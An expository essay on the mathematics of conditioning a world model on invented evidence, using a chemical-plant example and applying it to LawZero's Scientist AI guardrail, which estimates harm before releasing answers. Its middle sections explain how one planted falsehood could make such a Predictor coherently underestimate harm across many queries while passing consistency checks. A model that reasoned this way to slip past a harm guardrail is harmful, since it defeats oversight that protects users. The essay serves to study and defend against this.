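# Distortions that conditioning a world model on invented evidence cannot produce

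## World models, conditioning and invented evidence

A world model is a system that assigns probabilities to statements about the world, both on their own ("it will rain tomorrow") and given other statements ("it will rain tomorrow, given that the barometer is falling"). A weather service runs a narrow world model, while broader ones take questions in ordinary language. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain account of the Montreal nonprofit's design, gives a typical example in which the model receives the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns a probability of 0.05, or 5%.

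If a world model treats something nobody observed as true and derives all its other answers from it, those answers will be biased, perhaps badly. They will still be consistent with one another, so cross-questioning the model won't reveal the bias. How much this kind of bias can distort the answers, and which errors it cannot produce, are questions in probability theory that bear directly on at least one proposal for safe AI.

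### A seal, a leak and an alarm

A chemical plant has a seal that is defective with probability 0.1. A leak occurs with probability 0.5 if the seal is defective and 0.02 if it is not. An alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if there is a leak and 0.05 if there is none.

Suppose there are 10,000 such plants. In 1,000 of them the seal is defective, and 500 of these leak. In the other 9,000 the seal is sound, and 180 of these leak. That makes 680 leaks, so the probability of a leak is 6.8%. The alarm sounds in 612 of the 680 plants that leak and in 466 of the 9,320 that do not, so it sounds in 1,078 plants, or 10.8%.

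Once the alarm goes off, only the 1,078 plants with a sounding alarm still matter. Of these, 612 leak, so the probability of a leak rises from 6.8% to 56.8%. Conditioning means discarding every case in which the evidence is false, keeping the others in their old proportions, and counting again. If E is the evidence and P stands for the probabilities before it arrived, the new probability of any statement A, written P(A | E), is P(A and E)/P(E), provided P(E) is above zero. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, a philosophical study of which changes of belief can count as conditioning, describes this as the standard norm for responding to new evidence.

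The probabilities P are the prior, meaning the probabilities the model holds just before it learns from the next item of data. Even a model that has already learned from a lot of data has a prior in this sense.

### An inspection that never happened

Suppose next that the model conditions on a report that reads "inspection passed". Inspectors are usually right, passing a defective seal with probability 0.1 and a sound one with probability 0.9. Of the 1,000 plants with a defective seal, 100 remain, and of the 9,000 with a sound seal, 8,100 remain. The report depends only on the seal, so the leak rates stay at 50% for defective seals and 2% for sound ones, and 50 + 162 = 212 of the remaining 8,200 plants leak. The probability of a leak has dropped to about 2.6%.

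If an inspector had really filed that report, 2.6% would be the right answer, but no inspection took place. The report is invented evidence, an event that the model conditions on even though nobody observed it. The resulting probabilities, written Q, make up the distorted model. The undistorted P is the reference model, the standard for judging Q.

| Question | Reference model P | Distorted model Q |
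|---|---|---|
| Is the seal defective? | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Is there a leak? | 6.8% | 2.6% |
| Does the alarm sound? | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Is there a leak, given that the alarm sounds? | 56.8% | 32.3% |
| Is there a leak, given that it is silent? | 0.76% | 0.28% |
| Is the seal defective, given a leak? | 73.5% | 23.6% |

One false report has changed every answer in the table, including those about the alarm, even though the report was only about the seal. Someone who sees only the right-hand column will find no inconsistency. Leaks with an alarm make up 32.3% of 7.2%, or 2.3%, and leaks without one make up 0.28% of 92.8%, or 0.3%. Together they give the 2.6% in the second row. Any other cross-check will also agree, because the distorted answers are all shares of the same population, the 8,200 plants left in the count, and so cannot contradict one another. Conditioning on any event with positive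 probability, true or false, yields another probability distribution.

Conditioning on the report multiplies the probability that the plant has a defective seal by 0.12 (0.1 divided by 0.82, the overall probability of the report) and the probability that it has a sound seal by 1.10. This factor, Q divided by P in each state, is the density ratio, and it fully describes how Q distorts P.

A cruder bias would be detectable. Suppose a model lowers its probability of a leak to 2.6% but still gives a 10% chance that the seal is defective, a 50% chance of a leak if it is, and a 2% chance if it is sound. Those other answers imply a 6.8% chance of a leak, so the model's probabilities are incoherent, meaning that they violate the axioms of probability. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) notes that incoherence exposes whoever holds the probabilities to a sure loss. Here, a gambler can pay the model 2.6 cents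 for a ticket worth a dollar if the plant leaks. The gambler then sells the model two tickets at the model's own prices, one worth a dollar if there is a leak and the seal is defective (5 cents), and the other worth a dollar if there is a leak and the seal is sound (1.8 cents). The payouts cancel whatever happens, and the gambler keeps 4.2 cents.

No such trick works against Q. A gambler who has the reference model can still profit by buying tickets for 2.6 cents that are worth 6.8 cents on average, but this requires knowing about the planted evidence, which Q's answers alone do not reveal.

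### The Scientist AI argument

Distortions of this kind matter for Scientist AI, the design that LawZero is working on. Yoshua Bengio, its scientific director, and a group of co-authors proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The aim is a system that estimates how likely things are and has no goals of its own. It starts from a prior over theories of how the world works, in which a theory's probability shrinks exponentially with the number of bits needed to write it down. It then conditions on data, so that theories gain weight if they made the data likely. The result is the Bayesian posterior. (The proposal reserves the term "world model" for the part that generates theories and leaves the answering of questions to a separate "inference machine". For the arithmetic of conditioning the two can count as one system.)

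In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a formal safety argument for the component that answers the questions, which they now call the Predictor. It is a neural network trained toward the posterior. The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", and no training signal may depend on the effects of the Predictor's answers in the world. In the study of invented evidence, this honest posterior serves as the prior P, which is what the Predictor should report before anything false is introduced.

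The Predictor also acts as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a designated harm with and without the release, and it withholds the answer if the difference is too large. In LawZero's toy example, a user asks whether certain steps would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would succeed and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the system returns no prediction.

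All this depends on harm estimates that are not too low. The plant is a small-scale example of the danger. If its operators shut it down whenever the estimated probability of a leak exceeds 5%, they would close it if they used the reference model but keep it running if they used the distorted one.

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, raises the log-odds of the harm by more than a set threshold compared with using a system that never answers. The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so a rise from 1% to 2% is about as large on this scale as a rise from 33% to 50%. The argument covers only harms that a single mistaken answer is unlikely to cause. To cause one of these, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm repeatedly, across many queries or users, with errors that are consistent with one another.

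Their theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that training has produced a dangerous Predictor. The bound is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors at initialization in any group with roughly the same training loss, multiplied by the factor by which training can raise that fraction. They expect the fraction to be tiny because coordinated patterns of error are rare, and the factor to be modest because training does not reward a Predictor for its effects on the world. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *The Scientist AI* that a network with random weights is unlikely to have a persistent goal, because that would take many coordinated choices that rarely arise by chance. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the statement released with the formal argument, stresses that the claim covers only hidden goals in the Predictor itself,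 not deliberate misuse or one-off honest mistakes.

Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might take 100 wrongly approved turns of conversation with each, or 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1% of the Predictors at a given loss made each of these errors, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 0.01 to the power 10,000, or 10 to the power −20,000.

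Invented evidence completely removes the independence between errors. If the Predictor conditions on a fictitious clinical finding that this style of conversation is harmless, that one falsehood can lower its risk estimates on every turn and for every user, by amounts that are exactly consistent with each other.

Bengio and colleagues do not rely on the 1% figure, which they call illustrative, and they point out that the theorem does not assume independence. They also count among the dangerous cases a Predictor that gives too much weight to a hidden malicious agent as the explanation of its data, which comes close to conditioning on invented evidence for that agent. In an appendix, they expect that a Predictor which stays coherent while steering toward a harm would conflict with the constraints its training objective places on paraphrases, entailments and contradictions. This is harder to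 defend in general, because a Predictor that conditions on a falsehood satisfies all of these constraints.

The objective must still penalize the distorted Predictor, because by design only the honest posterior has zero loss. The penalty has to come from a mismatch with the posterior, since the Predictor's answers are consistent with one another. The theorem does not establish whether such Predictors are as rare as other coordinated patterns of error. Their frequency is part of the fraction that is argued to be small but has not been shown to be small for specific scenarios.

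### Coherent answers can still be wrong

Some current language models are already close to coherent without this special training. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven frontier models with the Scientist AI design in mind. In one kind of item, a model reads the track records of a few news sources and their reports on whether a textile plant will close. It then answers several questions in separate calls, so that no answer can influence another: how likely the plant is to close, how likely a particular source is to be careful, how likely the closure is if that source is careful, and how likely it is if the source is careless.

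The answers should obey the law of total probability, which also gave the 6.8% for leaks. Under this law, an event's overall probability is the sum of its probabilities in each case, weighted by the probability of that case. For one textile plant, the correct figures are 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. The overall probabilities from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from their own weighted sums by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

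Every item had a known correct answer, so Potash could measure accuracy separately. Within each model, a larger gap between the direct answer and the total tended to go with a larger error (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). This is partly arithmetic, because when two figures for the same thing disagree, at least one is wrong. But a small gap does not guarantee a small error. Where the gap was at most 0.1 in log-odds, the direct answers were still off by 0.21 to 0.41 on average, depending on the model. Some of that error comes from items that give frequencies only in words such as "usually", which a model has to turn into numbers.

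The invented inspection report is the extreme case. The distorted model's direct answer about leaks is wrong by about 1.0 in log-odds, but the gap that Potash measures is exactly zero.

### What no false report could have caused

If consistency checks cannot expose the distortion, the remaining option is to compare the suspect model with a reference model, which may be an exact calculation or a second system known to be sound. If the two differ in a way that no invented report could have caused, something other than conditioning must have contributed to the distortion.

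The answer depends on what the prior allows and on what the evidence may be about. A false report about the seal cannot change how often the alarm sounds when there is no leak. A false report about the alarm's maintenance can, provided the prior has room for a badly maintained alarm. With that proviso, there are five candidate limits:

- Conditioning cannot lift a probability off zero, nor multiply any probability by more than one divided by the prior probability of the evidence.
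- Evidence that bears only on a set of alternatives, such as the possible states of the seal, leaves alone every probability conditional on one of them, and so does a Jeffrey update, which shifts the alternatives' probabilities without making any of them certain.
- Reweighting the possible states of the world does not rewrite a mechanism, the rule by which a variable arises from its direct causes, and it is mechanisms that determine why, in an example from *Math for AI safety* (2026), seeing smoke changes the probability of fire while making smoke with a machine need not.
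- A model can condition only on what reaches it, which for a language model means text, so that in the terms of *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) the evidence concerns what the model's "cameras" would show and never the bare facts behind it.
- The prior is a weighted average of the probabilities that would follow from each possible report, as Huttegger proves in a general form, so conditioning cannot push the same probability down whatever the report turns out to be.

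## Events the prior rules out, and the price of unlikely ones

Conditioning only discards cases and rescales the rest. If none of the 10,000 plants has a certain feature, none of the plants left in the count will have it either. If P(A) = 0, then P(A and E) = 0, because the cases where A and E both hold are among the cases where A holds. So P(A | E) = P(A and E)/P(E) is also 0. Likewise, if P(A) = 1, the negation of A has probability 0 and keeps it, so P(A | E) = 1.

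The same comparison limits every probability in between. P(A and E) cannot exceed P(A), and therefore

P(A | E) ≤ P(A)/P(E).

Evidence that had a probability of one half can at most double the probability of anything. The same bound applied to the negation of A means that P(A | E) cannot fall below 1 − (1 − P(A))/P(E). A report with a prior probability of 95% can raise the plant's 6.8% chance of a leak to at most 7.2% or lower it to no less than 1.9%.

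### Conditioning in a larger space

The plant has three yes-or-no features (seal, leak and alarm), which combine into eight possible states. These states form 255 non-empty sets, and conditioning the prior on each set gives a different distribution, so evidence about the three features can produce exactly 255 distributions, counting the prior itself. The distorted model from the invented inspection is not one of them, because it keeps all eight states possible but changes their proportions, which conditioning on a set of these states cannot do. The report "inspection passed" belongs to a larger space, where each state splits into a version with the report and one without it.

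In *Updating Subjective Probability*, Diaconis and Zabell (1982) showed exactly when a single change of belief from P to Q, over a finite or countable set of states, can be represented as conditioning in a larger space, which philosophers call superconditioning. By their Theorem 2.1, this is possible if and only if there is a constant B such that Q(ω) ≤ B × P(ω) for every state ω. In other words, the density ratio Q/P must be bounded. A set of alternative posteriors has to meet a further condition.

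The proof is short. Write R for the probabilities in the larger space, which must agree with P about the original states. Suppose first that Q results from conditioning R on some event E. Then

Q(ω) = R(ω and E)/R(E) ≤ R(ω)/R(E) = P(ω)/R(E),

so B = 1/R(E) is a ceiling.

For the converse, we construct the evidence from Q and the ceiling B. If B = 1, Q never exceeds P, and since both sum to one, they are equal. If B > 1, we split each state ω into a version with a report and a version without. The version with the report gets probability Q(ω)/B, and the other gets the remainder, P(ω) − Q(ω)/B, which is never negative because Q(ω) ≤ B·P(ω). The two versions add up to P(ω), so the larger space agrees with the prior. Because Q sums to one, the report has probability 1/B. Conditioning on it divides Q(ω)/B by 1/B, which gives Q(ω).

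Suppose we want to raise the probability of a leak from 6.8% to 90%. Of the 10,000 plants, 680 leak. Imagine an anonymous warning letter that reaches all 680 of them and about 76 of the 9,320 sound ones. If we discard every plant that didn't get a letter, 680 of the remaining 756 leak, which is 90%. The original model assigned no probabilities to letters, and no letter needs to exist.

On a finite set of states, the density ratio has a ceiling unless Q gives positive probability to a state to which P gives zero. This is because the ratio is finite wherever P is positive, and there are only finitely many states. As Huttegger notes, the condition in the theorem then reduces to the requirement that whatever has positive probability afterwards had positive probability before. If all eight states of the plant start with positive probability, conditioning on some conceivable report can produce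 any distribution over them, including one in which the alarm sounds only when nothing leaks.

This makes superconditioning a very permissive standard, because it lets us tailor the report to the answer we want. Diaconis and Zabell were wary of it as practical advice. They describe a surgical team that has assigned probabilities to the eight possible outcomes of three operations and then hears that another hospital had 80 successes in 100 attempts. That news is not an event in the team's space of eight outcomes. The team could try to imagine a larger space that includes the news and work out what it would have believed before hearing it. But the team would then have to assess P(A and E) for every event A, where E is the news, and they point out that this is no simpler than reassessing all the probabilities directly.

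Huttegger calls the larger space an idealization too, but concludes that if no proposition in any space could have produced a change in probabilities, then no learning event supports that change. Huttegger also uses Brian Skyrms's model of an automaton to suggest where the missing propositions might be. The automaton's engineer sees its probabilities shift for no reason that the engineer's vocabulary can express, but in its machine language the automaton is conditioning on an ordinary proposition. A neural network could well be like this.

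If the evidence must concern the model's own states, conditioning cannot produce most distributions, even with Jeffrey updates. A Jeffrey update multiplies the probabilities of all states within one alternative by the same factor, so at least two states share a factor unless the update sets every state's probability separately. Gyenis, Rédei and Wroński (2026), in *Uncountably many conditionally inaccessible decisions exist in every finite probability space*, use this to describe the "Bayes blind spot", the distributions that respect the prior's zeros but that no Jeffrey update can produce without setting every state's probability separately. With three or more states, all possible under the prior, a distribution Q is in the blind spot exactly when its density ratio to the prior is different in every state. Few distributions have the same ratio in two states, so almost all are in the blind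 spot. *A Further Look at the Bayes Blind Spot* (2022) extends the result to countably infinite sets.

The gap can change decisions. For any Q in the blind spot, Gyenis and colleagues construct two actions such that one has the higher expected payoff under Q, while the other has the higher expected payoff under every Jeffrey update of P on partial information about Q. They set the difference between the payoffs in each state to the logarithm of the density ratio, minus a constant. The average of this logarithm is always lower under such an update than under Q. Because there are only finitely many partitions to learn about, they can choose a constant between the highest average under any update and the average under Q.

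### Infinitely many states

With infinitely many states, zeros in the prior are not the only strict limit, because the ratio of the new probability to the prior probability can be finite for every state and still grow without bound. Diaconis and Zabell compare two distributions for a count, such as the number of accidents in a year. In a geometric distribution, each additional accident multiplies the probability by the same factor, while in a Poisson distribution that factor keeps shrinking, so the tail is much thinner.

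When the Poisson and geometric distributions both have a mean of one, the geometric gives ten accidents about 4,800 times the probability that the Poisson does, and twenty accidents about 3 trillion times. This ratio grows without limit as the number of accidents rises, so conditioning on evidence of positive probability cannot turn the Poisson into the geometric. It can turn the geometric into the Poisson, using evidence with a probability of up to 68%, because the Poisson probability is never more than 1.47 times the geometric one.

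A model that treats accidents as Poisson therefore cannot acquire a geometric tail from one invented report, but it can come very close. Truncating the geometric distribution after twenty accidents removes about one part in two million of its probability, and the ratio of geometric to Poisson probabilities is then bounded again. The report needed to produce this truncated distribution has a probability of about one in 3 trillion.

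For continuous quantities, Diaconis and Zabell require that the new distribution Q have a bounded density relative to the old distribution P. Suppose a model's temperature forecast is a bell curve. Conditioning on one event of positive probability cannot shift the whole curve up a degree while keeping its width, because the ratio of the shifted curve to the old one grows without limit in the upper tail. Conditioning can shift and narrow the curve together, as happens with an ordinary thermometer reading.

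### The price of a distortion

The ceiling B also measures how improbable the invented evidence has to be. The report in the proof had probability 1/B, and the smallest ceiling that works is the largest density ratio. So the most probable evidence that could turn P into Q has a probability of one divided by that ratio. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio expresses this improbability in bits, and each extra bit halves the maximum probability of the evidence.

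Information theorists call this quantity the Rényi divergence of order infinity. In *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, van Erven and Harremoës (2012) prove that it is also the logarithm of the largest ratio Q(A)/P(A) over all events A, so comparing the two models on a single question gives a lower bound on it. They relate it to the "worst-case regret" of coding with one distribution when the other was available. A forecaster who sticks with P when Q is right loses at most this many bits of predictive score in total, however long the data run.

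For the leak, which starts at 6.8%, the prices are as follows.

| New probability of a leak | Largest density ratio | Highest possible probability of the evidence | Price in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.07 | 93.2% | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 1.07 | 93.3% | 0.10 |
| 5% | 1.02 | 98.1% | 0.03 |
| 50% | 7.4 | 13.6% | 2.9 |
| 90% | 13.2 | 7.6% | 3.7 |
| 100% | 14.7 | 6.8% | 3.9 |

A report to which the model assigned a probability of 93% can be enough to cut the probability of a leak to 0.1%, but raising it to 90% requires evidence with a probability of at most 7.6%. The two changes are of similar size on the log-odds scale (4.3 and 4.8), yet the increase requires evidence with 37 times as many bits of surprisal. This is because evidence can suppress a rare event by excluding only the few cases in which it happens, while making the event likely requires excluding most of the cases in which it does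 not.

This asymmetry is bad for a guardrail, because the dangerous error is an estimate that is too low. The plant's operators, with their 5% threshold, would keep it running after a false report that was 98% likely anyway. In LawZero's toxin example, invented evidence with a surprisal of only half a bit can cut the chance of harm from 30% to 1%. Lowering the estimate requires unlikely evidence only when harm is the likely outcome, as in going from 99% to 1%, which takes 6.6 bits.

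These figures are minimums, and real reports are usually less probable than the minimum requires. The "inspection passed" report had a probability of 82%, or 0.29 bits. The minimum for its effect on the probabilities of the seal's condition is only 0.13 bits, because a report that always passed sound seals could have had the same effect with a probability of 91%. Someone who asked only about leaks would calculate a lower minimum, 0.06 bits, because merging states can lower the largest ratio but never raise it. This is an instance of what van Erven and Harremoës call the data processing inequality.

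They also prove a result that distinguishes ordinary conditioning from superconditioning. If Q is P conditioned on an event in the original space, the density ratio is the same in every state that remains possible, so the average of its logarithm under Q equals the logarithm's maximum. Otherwise, the average is lower. For the inspection report, the average is 0.10 bits and the maximum is 0.13 bits, so the evidence came from outside the eight states.

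Now suppose there are 100 plants whose leaks are independent, and the distorted model gives each leak a probability of 0.1%. The bits for independent leaks add up to about 10, so the evidence can have had a probability of no more than about one in 1,000. This limit still holds if the leaks depend on one another in the distorted model. If each of the 100 leaks has a probability of 0.1%, the probability of at least one is 10% or less, so the probability that no plant leaks must be at least 90%. Under the prior, that probability is 0.932 to the power 100, or about 0.09%, so the ratio between the two is above 1,000.

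Ten bits would be some protection, but only if the harms are independent under the prior. If one bad batch of seals makes all 100 plants leak together or not at all, suppressing the batch takes a tenth of a bit and covers every plant. For the mental-health chatbot, cutting 10,000 independent risks from 6.8% to 0.1% each would require about 1,000 bits. If all of them depend on a single question with the same 6.8% probability, the fictitious clinical finding requires a tenth of a bit.

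Very rare harms take few bits to suppress, even when they are independent. Removing a harm of small probability p takes about 1.44p bits, so the total is about 1.44 bits times the expected number of harms under the prior. Removing ten thousand independent harms, each with a probability of one in a million, takes 0.014 bits altogether.

The Scientist AI prior penalizes theories for their length, so a false belief that needs an elaborate theory takes a lot of invented evidence to produce. Making a 50-bit theory nearly certain before any real data takes roughly 50 bits of such evidence. Every theory that can be written down has a nonzero probability, so the prior strictly rules out only theories that the model has no means of writing down.

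### Possibilities the model never conceived

A hypothesis that nobody thought of had no prior probability, which is different from having a prior probability of zero. Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, proposes a rule for such cases. The new beliefs are acceptable if someone could have reached them by first extending the old probabilities, unchanged, to cover the new distinctions and then conditioning as usual.

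In Piermont's example, a patient gives three diseases, A, B and C, probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The doctor calls to explain that C comes in two variants, which the patient had never considered, and that tests have ruled one of them out. If the patient divides C's probability equally between the variants, ruling one out removes 1/8, and the new probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. A different division would give different numbers, but A must remain twice as probable as B, because the news is only about C, and A's probability must end up between 1/2 and 2/3.

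How tightly the old beliefs constrain the new ones depends on how the evidence relates to what the person could already describe. If the evidence does not fully contain any possibility, however narrow, that the person had distinguished before, the only restriction is that events with probability zero keep probability zero. Piermont compares learning such evidence to a paradigm shift. This is the same result as for finite sets, derived differently.

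Whether a new hypothesis can gain probability depends on which category of the prior it falls into. Suppose the disease is a fourth one, D. If the patient had reserved 5% for "something else", D can take all of it, and evidence with a surprisal of 4.3 bits can make D certain. If the patient was sure the disease was A, B or C, "something else" had probability zero, so D stays at zero. If the patient had never formed the category "something else", there is no old probability to preserve. This third case matters when a suspect model is compared with a reference model, because a statement that the reference model cannot express provides no test, whatever probability the suspect model gives it.

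### Evidence with probability zero

The proof that events with probability zero stay at zero divides by P(E), so it applies only when the evidence E has positive probability. This restriction matters for continuous quantities. If pressure can take any value in a range, each exact value typically has probability zero, yet one of them is the actual pressure. Learning that value should raise its probability from zero to one.

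To allow conditioning on an event E with probability zero, some theorists treat conditional probability as basic instead of deriving it from a ratio. Diaconis and Zabell recall Bruno de Finetti's version, in which P(A | E) is the fair price now for a bet on A that takes effect only if E occurs. The ratio formula is then a theorem when P(E) is positive, and the betting price can still exist when the ratio is 0/0.

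The standard mathematical treatment, due to Andrei Kolmogorov, specifies conditional probabilities for a whole family of possible evidence at once and requires that they average back to the prior. In *Improper Regular Conditional Distributions*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2001) give an example in which two very different rules for learning an exact number between 0 and 1 both satisfy this definition. Each number has prior probability zero, and the family of events contains only countable sets and their complements. One rule gives the learned number probability one, while the other leaves it at zero. They reject the second rule as a degree of belief because coherence, in their sense, requires evidence to have probability one once it is learned. When a countable list of events generates the family, a rule can violate this requirement only on a set of outcomes with probability zero.

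A related difficulty, the Borel paradox, affects more familiar cases. Suppose two gauges give independent readings, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the model conditions on a report that they agree exactly. The result depends on whether the report gives their difference as zero or their ratio as one, even though both describe the same event. With the difference, the shared reading is above one half with probability 50%. With the ratio, the probability is 75%, because a narrow band of ratios around one is wider at high readings.

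Kolmogorov replied that any two such descriptions disagree only on outcomes whose total probability is zero. Seidenfeld and colleagues answer that, with enough descriptions, the disagreement can spread to all outcomes. For invented evidence, Kolmogorov's reply is weak even with two descriptions, because the outcomes on which they disagree almost never occur naturally, but whoever invents the evidence can choose one deliberately.

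If the model may condition on events of probability zero, other events with prior probability zero can gain positive probability. The reachable distributions then depend on conditional probabilities that the unconditional prior does not determine, so a reference model would have to specify them separately. In practice, this rarely arises. A reading on a gauge that displays three decimal places represents an interval rather than a point, and if the readings are uniform, each has a surprisal of about 10 bits. Finite texts can also all have positive probability, because there are only countably many of them.

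### Predictors that give every text some probability

Early language models estimated probabilities by counting word sequences in a training text, so they gave zero probability to any sequence that didn't occur there. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* explains why this is a problem in speech recognition, where a program multiplies the prior probability of a sentence by the probability of the sound given the sentence. If the prior is zero, so is the product, and the program will never transcribe that sentence, however clear the recording. Engineers therefore "smoothed" the counts by moving a little probability to unseen sequences.

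Modern neural language models automatically give every possible next token (a chunk of text) some probability. Their last step, the softmax, takes the exponential of each token's score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. Exponentials are always positive, so no token gets zero probability, apart from rounding in the computer's arithmetic. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a side effect, which is that models give some probability to token sequences that never occur in training. The software that splits text into tokens always splits a given text the same way, so the other sequences that could spell the same text never appear in the training data.

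Vieira and colleagues corrected this by conditioning six GPT-2 and Llama models on the event that the whole output is cut in the standard way. If this event has probability Z, conditioning multiplies the probability of every standard sequence by 1/Z, which improves the model's score on any standard text by exactly −log2 Z bits. The improvement ranged from 0.8 to 2.0 bits, depending on the model, and was the same on two collections of text apart from rounding. The models' own outputs were therefore entirely standard only about 25% to 57% of the time. The evidence here was true, but conditioning on an invented event with the same probability would multiply the probability of every sequence consistent with that event by the same factor.

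Sampling from the conditioned model can also take more computation when the condition is unlikely. The simplest exact method is to generate outputs until one satisfies the condition, which takes 1/Z attempts on average. For these models that is two to four attempts. It would be about 1,000 for a condition with 10 bits of surprisal, and about a quadrillion for one with 50 bits. A network that has absorbed the distortion into its weights does not need these repeated attempts.

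Vieira and colleagues also tried a faster method, which blocks each non-standard token as it comes up and rescales the probabilities of the rest. This rules out the same sequences but changes the relative probabilities of the permitted ones, so it is not conditioning on the same event. Checking only which sequences are impossible would not distinguish the two methods.

A network may be unable to raise a token's probability beyond a certain point, even if that probability is positive. In the usual design, a token's score is the dot product of its vector and a vector that represents the preceding text. *Stolen Probability* (2020) shows that this limits tokens whose vectors lie in the interior of the region spanned by the others. Whatever the preceding text, some other token scores higher, so an interior token's probability stays below one half. This is a limit on what the network can compute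 and does not depend on the evidence. The effect was relatively common in smaller models.

These probabilities may not be about the world at all. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) distinguishes the probability of a text from the probability of the event it refers to, and Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) found in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* that the two can differ greatly. Under some conditions, all the models they tested, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, did worse than chance at ranking unlikely events above impossible ones. For example, they could give a higher probability to a car getting a parking ticket from "the brake" than from "the explorer".

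In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) completed 70 phrases such as "baking a cake inside" with endings that were probable (an oven), improbable (an airfryer), impossible (a freezer) or inconceivable (a sigh). In all five neural models, the average probability of the ending fell from each category to the next. People who rated the same events from 0 to 100 gave the impossible ones 5.0 and the inconceivable ones 4.2 on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. A model can thus assign different text probabilities to two statements that people consider equally unlikely.

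When a model states its probabilities in numbers, the zero limit usually does not apply to a written "0%", because the figure is rounded. If the model rounds to whole percentages, 0% may stand for 0.4%, and evidence with a price of 7.8 bits could raise that to 90%. A jump from a written 0% rules out conditioning only if the reference calculation gives exactly zero.

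## Conditional probabilities that evidence leaves fixed

The invented inspection report left the leak rates at 50% for plants with defective seals and 2% for plants with sound ones. Inspectors pass 90% of sound seals whether or not the plant is leaking, so among plants with sound seals, conditioning on the report removes the same fraction of leaking plants as dry ones. The same is true among plants with defective seals.

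Conditional probabilities that the evidence leaves fixed provide a test even when the prior rules nothing out. The main difficulty in applying it is knowing which alternatives the evidence was about.

### The Jeffrey update

Let E₁, …, Eₙ be the cells of an evidence partition, exactly one of which is true. A Jeffrey update gives each cell a new probability Q(Eᵢ) and works out everything else from the formula

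Q(A) = P(A | E₁) × Q(E₁) + … + P(A | Eₙ) × Q(Eₙ).

The formula depends on a condition philosophers call rigidity: Q(A | Eᵢ) = P(A | Eᵢ) for every statement A and every cell Eᵢ with Q(Eᵢ) > 0. If rigidity holds, the formula is the law of total probability for Q. The formula also implies rigidity. Substituting "A and Eᵢ" for A eliminates every term but one, leaving Q(A and Eᵢ) = P(A | Eᵢ) × Q(Eᵢ), and dividing by Q(Eᵢ) gives rigidity.

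Ordinary conditioning on a cell is a Jeffrey update in which that cell's new probability is 1. Conditioning on an event outside the partition is also a Jeffrey update, provided that within each cell the event is equally likely in every state. The inspection report meets this requirement. It lowers the probability of a defective seal from 10% to 1.2%, and the formula then gives a leak probability of 0.5 × 0.012 + 0.02 × 0.988, or 2.6%.

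The philosopher Richard Jeffrey instead wanted the rule to handle observations that leave the observer unsure. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, he argues that much of the time we cannot formulate any sentence that we would be prepared to condition on. He borrows an example from Diaconis and Zabell. A listener is about to hear a recording of Shakespeare and thinks the reader is equally likely to be Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud. After hearing the voice, the listener is 90% sure it is Gielgud. Something in the sound justified the change, but few people could list the vocal features responsible. Diaconis and Zabell call the demand for such a list "a logician's parody of a complex psychological process".

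Jeffrey then asks how likely it is that the reader, whoever he was, loved Vivien Leigh. Suppose the listener had thought this 95% likely if the reader was Olivier and 5% likely if he was Gielgud. The voice is relevant only as evidence of who was reading, so these conditional probabilities do not change, and the overall probability falls from 50% to 14%.

Rigidity can fail even here. Diaconis and Zabell note in *Some Alternatives to Bayes' Rule* (1983) that the quality of the recording might hint at its date or manufacture. The probability that it dates from the 1930s, given that the reader is Olivier, would then change too, and the two-cell partition would be wrong. The formula assumes rigidity, but whether rigidity holds is a judgment about the evidence.

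Sometimes the content of the evidence makes that judgment easy. The surgical team that hears of 80 successes in 100 operations at another hospital has learned nothing about the order in which its own three operations will succeed or fail. If the team already considered all orders equally likely, Diaconis and Zabell suggest grouping the eight outcomes by the number of successes, from zero to three, so that it has to reassess only four probabilities. If it raises the probability of exactly two successes from 30% to 45%, each of the three possible orders goes from 10% to 15%. If a model given the same news shifted toward the order in which the failure comes last, something other than the news would have caused that shift.

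### A floor under the probability of a leak

When the evidence bears only on whether the seal is defective, the new probability of a leak is a weighted average of 50% and 2%, so it stays between those figures no matter how many reports someone invents or how emphatic they are. If a suspect model puts the probability of a leak at 1%, false evidence about the seal's condition cannot fully explain that figure.

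The same reasoning sets limits for every other question. The probability of an alarm is 6.7% with a sound seal and 47.5% with a defective one, so no evidence about the seal can move it outside that range. Once an alarm has sounded, the probability of a leak is 26.9% with a sound seal and 94.7% with a defective one, so it must stay between those two values.

How much protection this offers depends on where the floor lies. The plant's operators use a 5% threshold, so the 2% floor is too low to help them. Invented evidence can keep the plant running by pushing the probability of a defective seal below 6.25%. After an alarm, the floor is well above the threshold, so no falsehood about the seal can prevent the shutdown.

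The floor also assumes that the evidence can only distinguish sound seals from defective ones. Suppose half the sound seals are new and leak 0.5% of the time, while the other half are old and leak 3.5% of the time. The average for sound seals is still 2%, but a false report that the seal is sound and new lowers the probability of a leak to 0.5%. Most people would call that report evidence about the seal. The true floor is therefore the lowest leak rate in any category of seal that the evidence can identify.

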